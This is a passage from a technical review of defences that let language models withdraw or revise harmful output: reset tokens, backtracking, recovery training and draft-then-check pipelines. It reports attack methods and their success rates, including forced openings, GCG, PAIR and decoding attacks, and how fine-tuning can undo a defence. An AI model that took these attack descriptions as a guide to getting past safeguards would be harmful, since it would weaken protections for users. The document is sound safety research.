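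Unlike the reset token, the red flag token only detects harm, so the provider has to supply any replacement answer. Xhonneux and colleagues counted an answer as caught once the flag's probability passed 0.1% or 1%, depending on the model, so the provider doesn't have to wait for the model to emit the flag. This stopped nearly all attacks that used forced openings or repeated attempts against three small open-weight models. Since the model doesn't write a second answer, the failure seen with AutoDAN on Llama cannot occur, although Xhonneux and colleagues did not test that attack.

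### Results on a newer model

*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a replication. It shares two authors, Jianfeng Chi and Eric Smith, with the original reset-token paper. It applies the method to a version of Llama-8B that learned from DeepSeek's reasoning model to write out a chain of thought before answering. The comparison model had no reset token and learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for safe, helpful and mathematically correct answers.

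The reset model did worse than the comparison model on plain harmful requests, answering 84.4% of the StrongREJECT benchmark safely against 96.8%. When the researchers forced both models to continue from another model's unsafe reasoning, the figures were 67.5% and 79.2%. In 2024, this was the kind of attack the reset token handled best. The reset model did better on jailbreak prompts, with 74.0% against 72.9% on WildJailbreak and 78.5% against 68.9% on FORTRESS. It was slightly less helpful on the harmless requests in XSTest, at 75% against 78%.

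Training with the reset token still made the model much safer on both StrongREJECT tests, though reinforcement learning improved it more. Before either kind of training, the model answered only 57.8% of the StrongREJECT requests safely, and 45.1% when it had to continue from unsafe reasoning.

 

The two models also differed in their whole training method, not just the token, so the comparison can't isolate what resetting contributed. A cleaner test would suppress the token in the trained model, as Zhang and colleagues did with Llama-3-8B. Peng and colleagues also give no reset rates for this comparison, so it's unclear whether the model failed to detect the unsafe reasoning, as Gemma often did under AutoDAN, or reset and then wrote another harmful answer. These two failures would need different fixes.

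## Can a model delete only the offending passage?

A model can learn to delete a single passage, though deciding what to delete is harder. In one test, this ability reduced harmful answers from 18% to 1%.

A reset suits an answer that went wrong in its first few words. But if a long, useful answer contains one bad sentence, a reset throws away everything before it. Harmful words often come late. *Kelp* (2025), which describes a filter for streamed text, reports that the first harmful word fell within the first ten positions in only 1.25% of the samples it examined. But the text before that word isn't always worth keeping, because a model answering a harmful request may spend its first sentences agreeing to help.

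### BSAFE: copy the passage, then replace it

Sel and colleagues designed BSAFE (March 2025) to correct faults the user never asked for. In one of their examples, a user asks how a good leader operates, and the model gives a sensible answer but adds "He is smart and confident." Refusing would make no sense here, because the model only needs to write "They are smart and confident" instead and carry on.

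The model writes a backtrack token that names the broken policy, such as sexism, then copies the bad passage to mark exactly which words to remove. It then writes a replace token, followed by the safe version. Because each policy has its own token, an operator can make one kind of deletion rarer or switch it off, such as when a researcher is studying what a model knows about medicine.

Let $c$ be the safe text so far, $h$ the harmful passage and $s$ its replacement, with $B$ and $E$ for the two tokens. In simplified notation, training raises

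$$\log p(B\,h\,E\,s \mid x, c, h)$$

In Zhang and colleagues' reset training, the model sees the harmful text only as context and isn't trained to write it. BSAFE also trains the model to write harmful text, but only as a copy after the backtrack token.

Sel and colleagues generated the training data with Google's Gemma2 27B. For each example, they specified a topic, a type of harm, a severity and how many harmful sentences to include. The model wrote a question and an answer containing that many harmful sentences, with a correction after each one. This produced 128,000 question-and-answer pairs. To preserve general ability, the researchers added ordinary instructions and the training portions of two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH.

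They tested four small Gemma and Llama models by forcing the openings of their answers. On their own 100 examples, which start helpfully and then turn toxic, the attack succeeded 52–69% of the time against ordinary instruction-tuned models and 6–9% of the time with BSAFE. On 300 harmful requests from HEx-PHI, the rates were 61–77% without BSAFE and 5–6.3% with it.

Later training can weaken this defence. Sel and colleagues fine-tuned a BSAFE model on 100 harmful examples while keeping only its first few tokens close to the original. Forced openings then succeeded on 80.3% of HEx-PHI requests. The rate was 7.7% when they instead kept the model close to the original wherever it was likely to backtrack. A company that offers fine-tuning could impose this second constraint on its customers, but someone with a downloaded copy of the model could ignore it.

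### How the training data hurt answer quality

BSAFE barely changed scores on GSM8K and MATH, but its training data included problems from both, so those scores are weak evidence of its effect on ordinary conversation. In a later paper, Sel and colleagues found that their own recipe tended to produce generic examples and lower-quality answers. Gemini 2.0 compared a model trained on BSAFE's data with a standard instruction-tuned model on LMSYS, a collection of chat requests. The standard model won 71.8% of the comparisons and lost 28.2%.

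Their new recipe, BSAFE+, creates training data by inserting harmful text into good answers. The model to be trained first answers a real chat request. The researchers then use another prompt to generate a harmful continuation that fits the context, and they insert it at a random point. Because they have the original answer, they know where the harmful text starts and what should have come next, in the model's own wording. After training on this data, the model won 49.4% of comparisons and the standard model won 50.6%. Better data removed almost all of the loss, which suggests that learning to backtrack does not itself make answers worse.

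### Deleting by number

BSAFE+ supplies the supervised stage of Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback (RLBF), which Sel and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025 and posted in February 2026. An RLBF model writes two command tokens, a violation type and a deletion count, instead of copying the bad passage.

In the supervised stage, the model learns to write those two tokens and the original safe continuation. The printed formula omits the inserted violation from the model's input. This is probably a mistake, because a model trained that way would learn to delete text it had never written.

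The second stage trains the model on its own mistakes. The model writes complete answers, and a separate language model, the critic, looks for violations and marks where each one begins and ends. Each answer then gets a reward.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer and deletes nothing | +1.0 |
| Writes something harmful and leaves it in | −1.0 |
| Deletes a harmful passage and continues safely and usefully | +1.0 |
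| Deletes a harmful passage, but continues unsafely, incoherently or unhelpfully | −0.2 |
| Deletes a passage that was not harmful | −0.5 |

Training makes high-reward answers more likely, and a second term keeps the model practising the supervised examples.

The numbers determine how suspicious a model should be before it deletes something. Let $q$ be the chance that a passage is harmful and $s$ the chance that a correction would succeed. If the rest of the answer is safe, deleting earns more on average when

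$$q(0.8+1.2s) > 1.5(1-q)$$

If corrections always succeed, the model should delete whenever $q$ is above about 43%. Even if they always fail, it should delete whenever $q$ is above about 65%, because a failed correction is much less bad than an untouched violation.

Under this reward, a clean answer scores no higher than a harmful one that the model repairs, so there is little pressure to avoid the harm in the first place. The rule as written also gives a fixed penalty of 0.5 for deleting a safe passage, whatever comes next. A model that deletes a refusal and then gives harmful instructions would therefore lose less than one that gives the instructions straight away. Zhang and colleagues penalised that kind of late reversal directly in their preference pairs.

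### How well RLBF works

Sel and colleagues tested Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion. In the "middle filling" attack, harmful material follows a harmless beginning. Another attack changes the decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token. The table shows attack success rates, and the ranges in its first two rows cover all five models.

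| Test | Instruction-tuned | Reinforcement learning without deletion | BSAFE+ | RLBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful LMSYS requests, no added attack | 24–28% | 22–25% | 14–17% | 1–2% |
| LMSYS with middle filling | 68–81% | 61–72% | 3–6% | 3–7% |
| GCG on AdvBench | 65.6% | 62.6% | 6.6% | 4.7% |
| GCG on HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 38.3% | 5.7% | 4.3% |
| Decoding settings on MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 81.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
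| Decoding settings on HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 51.7% | 5.0% | 3.7% |

RLBF also matched or beat Circuit Breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing when it is about to produce harmful output. Circuit Breakers let through 2.0% to 13.4% of attacks in the four GCG and decoding tests.

Supervised training was enough against middle filling, which closely resembles the BSAFE+ training examples. It helped much less when the models began the harmful answers themselves. As with the reset token, the models needed a further stage of training before they reliably retracted harmful text they had generated.

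The most informative experiment kept the trained RLBF model but blocked its backtracking tokens. Its attack success rate on harmful LMSYS requests rose from 1% to 18%. If no safe answers turned harmful, the recovery rate $r$ was about 94%. The late-reversal rate $v$ can't have been much above 1%, because only about 1% of final answers were harmful when backtracking was allowed. The model trained by reinforcement learning without deletion scored 22% in the same comparison, so RLBF made first attempts only slightly safer. This small difference is consistent with RLBF giving the same reward for a repaired answer as for a clean one, and it counts against Sel and colleagues' suggestion that RLBF's advantage comes partly from avoiding violations.

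When the researchers blocked backtracking only in the middle of answers, the rate was 7%. About a third of the benefit therefore depended on deleting text mid-answer. The rest presumably came mostly from catching bad openings, which a reset could also do.

This comparison may overstate RLBF's advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning, which can do far better than it did here. Ordinary reinforcement learning barely improved on instruction tuning in this test, but Peng and colleagues' version, also without deletion, made a different model much safer on a different benchmark.

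RLBF largely preserved general ability, changing the scores of the largest Gemma and Llama models by at most 0.3 points on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths. Those tests don't measure over-refusal or needless deletions in harmless answers about sensitive subjects. The near-even LMSYS result comes from supervised training on the BSAFE+ data, so it doesn't show how reinforcement learning affected chat quality.

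### One passage or the whole answer?

Suppose a model is writing a guide to running a team. After 400 good tokens, it writes a 20-token sentence: "Give the oldest people in the team the simplest jobs, because they are slow to learn new software." It detects the fault immediately, and the finished guide is 600 tokens long whichever method it uses.

| | Full reset | BSAFE | RLBF |
|---|---|---|---|
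| Wasted tokens, including commands | 421 | 42 | 22 |
| Total tokens written | 1,021 | 642 | 622 |
| Copies of the bad sentence left in context | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Must the model find where the harm starts? | No | Yes | Yes |

RLBF's advantage shrinks if the model backtracks late. Its command counts back from the latest token, so if the model writes another 100 good tokens before issuing it, the command deletes those too. That wastes 122 tokens in total, compared with 521 for a full reset at the same point.

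None of these methods removes the bad sentence from the model's context. Doing so is easy when the sentence is the last thing the model wrote, but hard when more text follows it. A model stores intermediate results for every token in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again at each step. If the deleted words come last, the system can cut off the end of the cache. Otherwise, as *KVEraser* (2026) explains, the stored results before the deleted passage remain valid, but those after it are contaminated because the model computed them with the passage in context. *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts* (2026) therefore lets users choose how much of the later text to recompute.

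*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested partial deletion on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A separate guard model checked the answer as it was generated, while the system held back the latest 40 tokens from the user. If the guard detected harm, the system deleted those 40 tokens, cut the cache back and let the model try again, up to five times.

After the bad passage is deleted, the model resumes from the point where it began that passage, with no record of what went wrong. With ordinary resampling, 10.06% of final answers were harmful, compared with 12.28% in a pilot test with no intervention, so deletion alone probably helped only a little. When the system showed the model its deleted answer and asked for a brief self-criticism, the rate fell to 4.53%. Starting the new text with "oh I'm sorry, I just realized" instead lowered the rate to 6.09%. Most of the gain therefore did not require the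 model to see the deleted text, although Zhang and colleagues proposed that seeing mistakes helps models that use the reset token.

### The risk of cutting too little

In the team guide, RLBF should delete 20 tokens. If it deletes only nine, it removes the reason but leaves "Give the oldest people in the team the simplest jobs," in the answer. Those words are still offensive, and they make the model more likely to add another bad reason. Deleting 30 tokens would remove only ten good ones. When the boundary is uncertain, cutting too much is therefore safer, for example by going back to the start of the sentence or paragraph.

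The boundary of a harmful passage is often uncertain because words can become harmful only in combination. The method in *FORGE* (2026) finds the first point at which the text so far scores as toxic, then removes each of the preceding few tokens in turn to see which one was responsible. Training data rarely mark the boundary either. Zhang, Zhang and Yang (2026) note in *ADTGuard* that a label on a whole answer doesn't specify where the harm begins. BSAFE+ avoids this problem by inserting the harmful text itself, but a model's own mistakes don't have such clear boundaries, and RLBF has to rely on the critic to find them.

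Hu and colleagues' results also suggest that longer cuts work better. With a fixed buffer, allowing more retries stopped reducing the share of harmful answers at about 4.5%. Enlarging the buffer, which deletes more text each time, lowered it to about 1% for a similar delay. But the larger buffer also held more self-criticism, so the longer cut may not explain the whole improvement. Answer quality also gradually declined.

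If a request is harmful from the start, the offending passage may be the whole answer. Deleting the dangerous instructions but keeping "Sure, here are the steps" leaves the model committed to helping. A full reset removes that commitment without the model having to find the words that express it.

### Is partial deletion safer than a reset?

The tests in the two papers by Sel and colleagues do not settle this question. In the BSAFE paper's direct comparison on Gemma2 9B, forced openings succeeded on 45% of the 100 examples with "reset" and 9% with BSAFE. But Sel and colleagues say their reset model used Qi and colleagues' method, which does not delete anything. The examples also had the form that BSAFE was built to repair.

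The judge's instructions may have widened the gap. Under them, any harmful information was a failure, even if the model then refused to continue, and the forced opening was part of the answer. A model that couldn't delete the opening might therefore fail because of the attacker's words. This can't have happened every time, since the ordinary instruction-tuned model couldn't delete anything either and still passed 48% of the examples.

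The RLBF experiments did not include Zhang and colleagues' reset token. GCG succeeded on 4.7% of AdvBench requests with RLBF and on 16.5% of requests to Zhang and colleagues' Llama model trained to reset, but these figures are hard to compare because Zhang and colleagues started from base models and used a different mix of benchmarks. A fair comparison would train two copies of the same model on the same violations, one to delete the offending passage and the other to reset, and would test both on answers that start badly and on useful answers with a fault deep inside.

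## Is deletion needed, or is it enough to change course in the text?

Changing course in the text seems to be enough to stop a harmful answer. Some models learn to break off and refuse without deleting the harmful beginning, and they resist forced openings about as well as models that delete. Deletion may also keep harmful text the model has already written from reaching the reader.

The experiments that blocked the reset token and RLBF's backtracking tokens can't separate the effect of deletion from the effect of changing course. Both models had learned to change course by first writing a special token, so blocking that token prevented both. A model that had also been trained to write "Wait, I shouldn't help with this" might have stayed much safer with its token blocked.

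Training also mixes the effects of deletion and recovery. In *Backtracking for Safety* (2025), which introduced BSAFE, every training example of deletion is also an example of recovery. The withdrawn text stays in the context, so a model that has just written a reset token is in nearly the same position as one that has just written "Wait". Each has a harmful beginning and a signal to stop in its context, and must now write something safe.

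The ability to delete does not by itself produce this kind of recovery. *Reviser* (2026) describes models without safety training that write by moving a cursor and inserting or deleting tokens. The self-correcting versions fixed single words but never abandoned a line of thought. In 3,000 continuations of web text, they made 68,526 deletions, and all but 15 removed the token typed just before. When the researchers planted a stray token at the cursor, the models either deleted it with their next action or left it in place for at least five more actions.

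### Why models continue what they have begun

Autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a model to extend whatever it has started, explains both why recovery is rare and why training can teach it. Suppose a training example contains a token to which the model gives probability $p$, and let $z$ be that token's score before the model converts scores to probabilities. The training loss is $-\log p$, and its slope is

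$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = -(1-p)$$

Late in an ordinary refusal, the next token's probability $p$ might be 0.98, so the push on its score is only $1-p = 0.02$. If the example begins with harmful text and then switches to a refusal, the first word of the refusal might have a probability of 0.01, and the push is 0.99. Recovery examples therefore train the model at positions that ordinary refusals barely affect. Lyu and colleagues show that where the base model gives the next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, a small training step can shift its predictions by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$.

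Their account also predicts that a harmful phrase is dangerous anywhere in an answer, not just at the start. To test this, they began a model's reply with part of a real refusal, inserted the first words of a harmful answer at a random point, and had the model continue. This attack succeeded more than 75% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B.

Their defence trains the model to recover from the worst of these positions. For each harmful request, they insert the same 50 harmful tokens at 32 random points in a refusal and score each resulting partial answer $\tau$ by

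$$\Phi(\tau) = H(\tau) - R(\tau)$$

$H$ is the average log probability per token of the next part of the harmful answer. $R$ is the same average for whichever of four short refusals is most likely under the model. A high $\Phi$ means that the model strongly favors continuing the harmful answer. In the training example, the model returns to the refusal from the point where $\Phi$ is highest.

The table gives attack success rates for three copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat. All three were trained on the same harmful requests and refusals, and none can delete text it has already generated.

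| Training | 25 harmful tokens inside a refusal | 100 harmful tokens inside a refusal | Forced opening of 25 tokens | Forced opening of 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Recovery from the worst insertion | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

This is the cleanest measurement of recovery training on its own. The training cut the success rate of short forced openings from 75.3% to 3.8%, a drop about as large as the reset token produced on a different Llama model (85.0% to 2.6%). Recovery was less reliable after longer openings, and training at one position carried over only partly to others. On Gemma-2-9B, the model trained on insertions handled forced openings worse than the one trained on openings, at every length tested.

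### Learning to recover from unsafe reasoning

Reasoning models are a harder test, because they may write hundreds of words of unsafe reasoning before they answer. Self-ReSET, published in May 2026 by Zhang and colleagues (not the team behind the reset token), trains a model on its own unsafe reasoning. The trained model deletes nothing when it answers, despite the method's name.

During training, the model reasons about a request while a separate guard model labels every token. If the guard labels two tokens in a row as unsafe, the system stores the reasoning up to the first unsafe token. It keeps only the latest 256 fragments so that they reflect the model's current mistakes. The model then has to continue from a stored fragment, and it receives a reward of 1 if its final answer to a harmful request is safe and 0 otherwise. For harmless requests, it receives the reward only if it helps,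 which discourages blanket refusal.

The system samples 16 continuations from each starting point and compares their rewards. With $r_i$ as the reward of one continuation, training strengthens or weakens it in proportion to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If four of the 16 recover, each of the four gets $A \approx 1.73$ and each of the other 12 gets about $-0.58$. If none recover, there is nothing to compare, and the system drops that starting point. This is probably why it helps to cut the reasoning at the first sign of trouble. The model must sometimes recover by chance before training can make recovery more common.

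To test recovery, the researchers made each model continue from unsafe reasoning of different lengths. The table shows the share of safe answers. RECAP trains models on unsafe starts written by another model, and "Plain reinforcement learning" uses the same requests and rewards without those starts. The two models with "DS" in their names learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

| Model | Training | 50 tokens | 250 tokens | 750 tokens | Full reasoning |
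|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None added | 7.5% | 5.7% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| | Plain reinforcement learning | 56.6% | 48.1% | 44.3% | 40.6% |
| | RECAP | 60.4% | 45.3% | 39.6% | 40.6% |
| | Self-ReSET | 87.7% | 84.9% | 84.9% | 81.1% |
| DS-Llama-8B | None added | 17.9% | 10.6% | 15.4% | 13.0% |
| | Plain reinforcement learning | 52.8% | 35.8% | 26.0% | 22.0% |
| | RECAP | 72.4% | 56.9% | 43.1% | 40.7% |
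| | Self-ReSET | 82.1% | 76.4% | 62.6% | 63.4% |
| DS-Qwen-7B | None added | 13.7% | 11.5% | 9.2% | 8.4% |
| | Plain reinforcement learning | 31.3% | 17.6% | 7.6% | 11.5% |
| | RECAP | 38.9% | 21.4% | 17.6% | 14.5% |
| | Self-ReSET | 74.8% | 55.0% | 44.3% | 39.7% |

With Self-ReSET, Qwen3-8B recovered from complete unsafe reasoning 81.1% of the time, up from 2.8%, and it recovered almost as often when the initial unsafe reasoning was long as when it was short. DS-Qwen-7B improved only from 8.4% to 39.7%, and its recovery rate fell steadily as the unsafe reasoning got longer. For that model, going back to an early point and deleting everything after it might help a great deal, provided the deleted text was also removed from the context.

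The test favours Self-ReSET, since the unsafe starts resemble the ones used in its training. The test is also small. The percentages for Qwen3-8B are consistent with a set of 106 starts, so gaps of a few points mean little. But Self-ReSET also helped when the model wasn't given an unsafe start. On the jailbreak prompts in FORTRESS, Qwen3-8B gave safe answers 77.2% of the time with Self-ReSET and 62.7% with plain reinforcement learning. With Self-ReSET, it still complied with 96.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 98.8% before training.

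### Does it matter whose mistakes the model practises on?

RECAP, a method proposed by Peng and colleagues, trains a model to correct flawed reasoning that other models wrote. Half of the safety training prompts come with about 500 words of this reasoning for the model to continue. For harmful requests, it comes from a poorly aligned model that tends to help, and for harmless requests, from an overcautious model that tends to refuse. The reward depends on the final answer, so the model has to depart from the reasoning it was given to earn it. Training changes only how the model continues and does not teach it to write the flawed part.

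Peng and colleagues compared the reset token with plain reinforcement learning on DS-Llama-8B. The next table adds RECAP to their results, and is the closest thing to a direct comparison between deleting and changing course. The first four rows show the share of safe answers, and the last shows how often the model helped with harmless requests.

| Test | Before training | Reset token | Plain reinforcement learning | RECAP |
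|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, plain harmful requests | 57.8% | 84.4% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| StrongREJECT, after unsafe reasoning | 45.1% | 67.5% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 24.4% | 74.0% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| FORTRESS | 60.8% | 78.5% | 68.9% | 86.8% |
| XSTest, harmless requests | 90.4% | 75% | 78% | 91.9% |

RECAP beat the reset token on all five tests without deleting anything, so good recovery does not require deletion. The comparison doesn't show whether adding deletion would improve RECAP, because the reset model was also trained by a different method.

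Another experiment supports the idea that the benefit comes from practice at recovery. When Peng and colleagues replaced the flawed reasoning with safe reasoning, the trained model did worse than with plain reinforcement learning, because it could earn the reward just by continuing the safe reasoning. Putting flawed reasoning in front of every safety prompt also backfired, because the model got no practice at starting safely by itself.

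A model trained with RECAP resisted repeated attacks even though the bad text stayed in view. In one attack, the researchers let the model recover, told it to ignore the discussion so far, and inserted the same unsafe reasoning again. After three rounds, it still answered safely 97.4% of the time, compared with 69.7% for a model trained with plain reinforcement learning.

These scores seem to conflict with the Self-ReSET table, where RECAP on the same model scored only 40.7% after full unsafe reasoning. Zhang and colleagues had to rebuild RECAP themselves because its code was not yet public, but a poor copy is probably not the main reason for the gap. Their version scored 93.0% on WildJailbreak, above the 88.8% in the original paper, although the judges differed. There was a bigger difference in the tests. Peng and colleagues inserted the first 200 words of a weaker model's reasoning about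 plainly harmful requests, while the Self-ReSET test used whole chains of reasoning that the tested models had produced in response to jailbreaks. Models may reject unsafe reasoning more easily when it comes from another model than when it is reasoning they would have produced themselves.

### Noticing a mistake and correcting it

Recovery takes two steps. If $d$ is the chance that a model notices a bad start and $s$ is the chance that it then corrects it, the recovery rate is

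$$r = d \times s$$

Deletion can only help after the model has noticed something, and noticing is often the weak point.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models correct errors in maths and logic. The same error appeared either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, with everything else unchanged. The "blind spot" is the relative drop in the correction rate when the error is in the model's reply, so a model that fixes 80% of errors in the user's message but 20% in its own reply has a blind spot of 75%. Across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%.

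Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 11.7% of the time, and adding "Wait" raised that to 86.8%, slightly above its score with reasoning on. Training also helped Llama-3.1-8B, whose blind spot shrank by 76.0% after it learned from 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, even though over 98% of the examples had nothing to do with maths.

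These results suggest that a reset token may work partly by prompting the model to reconsider, as "Wait" does, whether or not any software removes the text. The apologetic phrase that Hu and colleagues added in CARE had a similar effect. However, Tsui planted the errors, which may have made them unusually easy to fix. When Tsui showed models their own real errors as if a user had written them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%.

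In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) measured noticing and correcting separately. They pushed Llama-3.3-70B off topic by strengthening an unrelated concept inside the model as it wrote, so that a question about probability might get an answer about body positions. Occasionally the model wrote something like "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. The researchers then gave the off-topic openings to the same model without the interference. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. So $r$ was at most about 13%, almost entirely because the model seldom restarted. The true figure may be lower, since the openings came from cases where the model had already corrected itself once.

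While the interference continued, only about half of the restarts improved the answer. This fits the reset token's weakness against AutoDAN, where deleting the answer also leaves the cause, the attack prompt, in place.

Training can also raise $d$ without raising $s$. After McKenzie and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction, it restarted more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed. They tried only one training recipe and never trained the model while the interference was active.

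### A model can detect harm and still not refuse

A model can detect harm internally without acting on it. *J-Anchor* (November 2026) uses a technique that translates a model's internal state into words it is disposed to say. It tracks two groups of words as the model reads a forced opening: refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and harm words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". Both signals weakened as the opening went on. By its end, the refusal signal had dropped to the level seen with harmless requests, while the harm signal was still above that level.

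Their defence restores the refusal signal. It records both signals just before the forced opening begins and uses the stronger one to set a target. Whenever the refusal signal falls below that target, the system adds the missing amount to the model's internal state. This requires no retraining and removes no text. Forced openings of 500 tokens succeeded 81.8% to 94.0% of the time on four undefended models, and at most 11.5% of the time with the defence. Refusals of harmless requests rose by at most 5.3 percentage points.

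Without the harm signal, attacks on Qwen3.5-4B succeeded 9.0% to 23.9% of the time, compared with 1% or less when it was used. This supports the view that the model still has useful information about the danger but fails to act on it. The evidence is weaker for Gemma 4, where pushing the internal state in random directions worked almost as well (0.3% of attacks succeeded). On the other three models, more than half of the long openings still worked after random pushes.

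### What deletion adds, and how to measure it

The judge in the J-Anchor tests read only the text that the model wrote after the forced opening. Ignoring the opening is reasonable because the attacker supplied it, but it means that deletion could not have improved the score. If the model itself writes 200 tokens of working instructions and then refuses, a judge that reads only the later text would miss the harm. Only deletion can prevent that harm, and only if the system withholds the text until the model has changed course. For unsafe reasoning, the need for deletion depends on whether the user can read the reasoning.

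No published experiment appears to have compared models given identical recovery training with and without deletion. Part of this comparison would be easy to run. Since a reset token leaves the withdrawn text in the context, researchers could generate each answer once and have the same judge score it with and without the withdrawn text. The difference between the scores would measure deletion's benefit to the reader, with training held equal.

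Testing two more versions of the model would show whether deletion also changes what the model does next. One would be trained on the same examples, but with an ordinary sentence, such as "I shouldn't continue with this", in place of the token. The other would keep the token, but the harmful text would also be erased from the model's context before the second attempt. All versions should be tested on harmful openings that the models wrote themselves as well as forced ones, because deletion can help least when the opening is forced.

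## Does drafting, checking and rewriting make the answer safer?

Drafting and checking can make answers much safer if the model has been trained to do this on many jailbreaks. Without that training, self-checking is less reliable, because the model often misses faults and sometimes makes a good answer worse. Resetting and backtracking require the model to detect a problem while it is writing. A draft-then-edit pipeline always includes a check, though the model may still miss the fault.

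### From revised training data to revised answers

Self-revision was first used in safety research to make training data. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave an Anthropic model trained only to be helpful requests designed to provoke harmful answers, then asked it to criticise and rewrite each answer. When one user wanted to get into a neighbour's wifi, the model first recommended an app, then criticised that answer as an invasion of privacy and rewrote it to advise against the idea. Each of the 182,831 requests went through four rounds of criticism and revision, and each round used one of the 16 written principles that made up the "constitution".

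Bai and colleagues then trained a new model on the requests paired with the revised answers, leaving out the original answers and the critiques. The new model learned to write the revised kind of answer at the first attempt, so it does no editing when someone uses it. This training lowers the share of harmful starts $p$ but does not directly raise the recovery rate $r$. A second stage used reinforcement learning, with a model judging which of two answers was less harmful.

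The first revision usually removed most of the harm. Later revisions raised harmlessness scores further, but helpfulness scores fell. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did almost as well when they rewrote the answer without a critique. Much of the benefit therefore came from the instruction to remove harmful content rather than from accurate critiques.

Small models have more trouble with this method. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) reports that it made Llama 3-8B 40% more harmless but 9% less helpful, and that training the model on its own poor revisions degraded its output. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) found that small models could recognise harm in a separate test but differed widely in how well they criticised their own answers.

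Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, moved the loop from training to everyday use. One model writes a draft, comments on it and rewrites it up to four times, with no extra training. If $x$ is the request, $y_t$ a draft and $f_t$ the comments on it, the model $M$ produces

$$y_{t+1} = M(x, y_0, f_0, \ldots, y_t, f_t)$$

so every earlier draft stays in view. Scores rose by about 20 points on average across seven tasks, none of which tested safety. In maths they rose by at most 0.2 points, because the models could not find their mistakes. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the maths answers. The gain grew to 5% or more when an outside source revealed whether an answer was wrong.

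### Answer-Then-Check

A jailbreak creates a similar problem, since the model has to find harm that someone has hidden. In September 2025, Cao and colleagues introduced a draft-then-edit pipeline called Answer-Then-Check. It tries to expose the harm by having the model outline its answer in one to five sentences, then check the outline against a safety policy.

Cao and colleagues built 80,426 training examples, 35,175 with harmful requests and 45,251 with harmless ones. About two-thirds of the requests in each group used jailbreak-style wording to disguise them. The researchers used an uncensored model to answer the harmful requests because ordinary models would have refused. A second model condensed each answer into an outline, and a third explained which policy the outline broke, or why it broke none. The researchers removed examples in which the explanation contradicted the verdict.

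The researchers trained one version of each model to imitate these examples. They trained a second version with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for writing a safe outline, giving a safe final answer, using the right format and not refusing harmless requests.

The next table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT. The first column averages results over the plain requests and seven kinds of jailbreak. PAIR, one of the strongest jailbreaks, uses another model to repeatedly reword the request based on the target's answers. The last column averages three tests of over-refusal.

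| Defence | Harmful answers, average | Harmful answers, PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.9% | 73.8% | 93.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 checks the finished answer | 21.9% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Ordinary safety training on WildJailbreak | 28.3% | 67.1% | 92.3% |
| STAIR-DPO, which reasons about the request first | 18.0% | 57.8% | 77.0% |
| Answer-Then-Check, imitation | 9.5% | 30.4% | 95.0% |
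| Answer-Then-Check, reinforcement learning | 0.7% | 3.2% | 96.8% |

Llama Guard 3 helped select the training data, supplied the safety reward and judged these answers, which could make the results in the last two rows look better than they are. Two other judges also ranked the reinforcement-learning version first on average. The judges disagreed more about how much risk remained. Against the imitation version, PAIR succeeded 30.4% of the time according to Llama Guard 3 and 9.9% according to a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark. *ShallowDefend* also found only moderate agreement between judges on individual answers.

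The training lowered the Llama model's average score on maths, coding and general knowledge from 61.9% to 59.8% with imitation and to 57.6% with reinforcement learning. The imitation version of Qwen2.5-7B took a third longer on maths problems, but it responded to harmful requests almost four times as fast because it refused briefly instead of writing long harmful answers.

A model trained with Answer-Then-Check usually refuses a request if its draft is unsafe, instead of rewriting the draft. Requests about self-harm are an exception, because a flat refusal could itself do harm. For these, Cao and colleagues added 524 training examples with supportive replies. Two judge models preferred the trained Llama's replies over those of ordinary Llama with Llama Guard in 82% and 83% of comparisons.

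### Does checking cause over-refusal?

Checking can make a model refuse too many harmless requests, particularly if its only guidance is an instruction to be careful. When Cao and colleagues prompted DeepSeek-V3 to put safety before helpfulness, its rate of harmful answers under two kinds of jailbreak fell from 64.7% to 20.0%. But it answered only 81.2% of the harmless XSTest requests, down from 94.8%.

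Answer-Then-Check avoided this loss, probably because more than half of its training examples were harmless and most of those looked like jailbreaks. Harmless examples also help when a separate filter does the checking. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters trained on synthetic text about both forbidden and permitted topics. Including the permitted topics improved robustness to attack by over 40%, and in early trials, adding topics that the filter had wrongly blocked reduced false alarms.

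### Does a draft reveal what a prompt hides?

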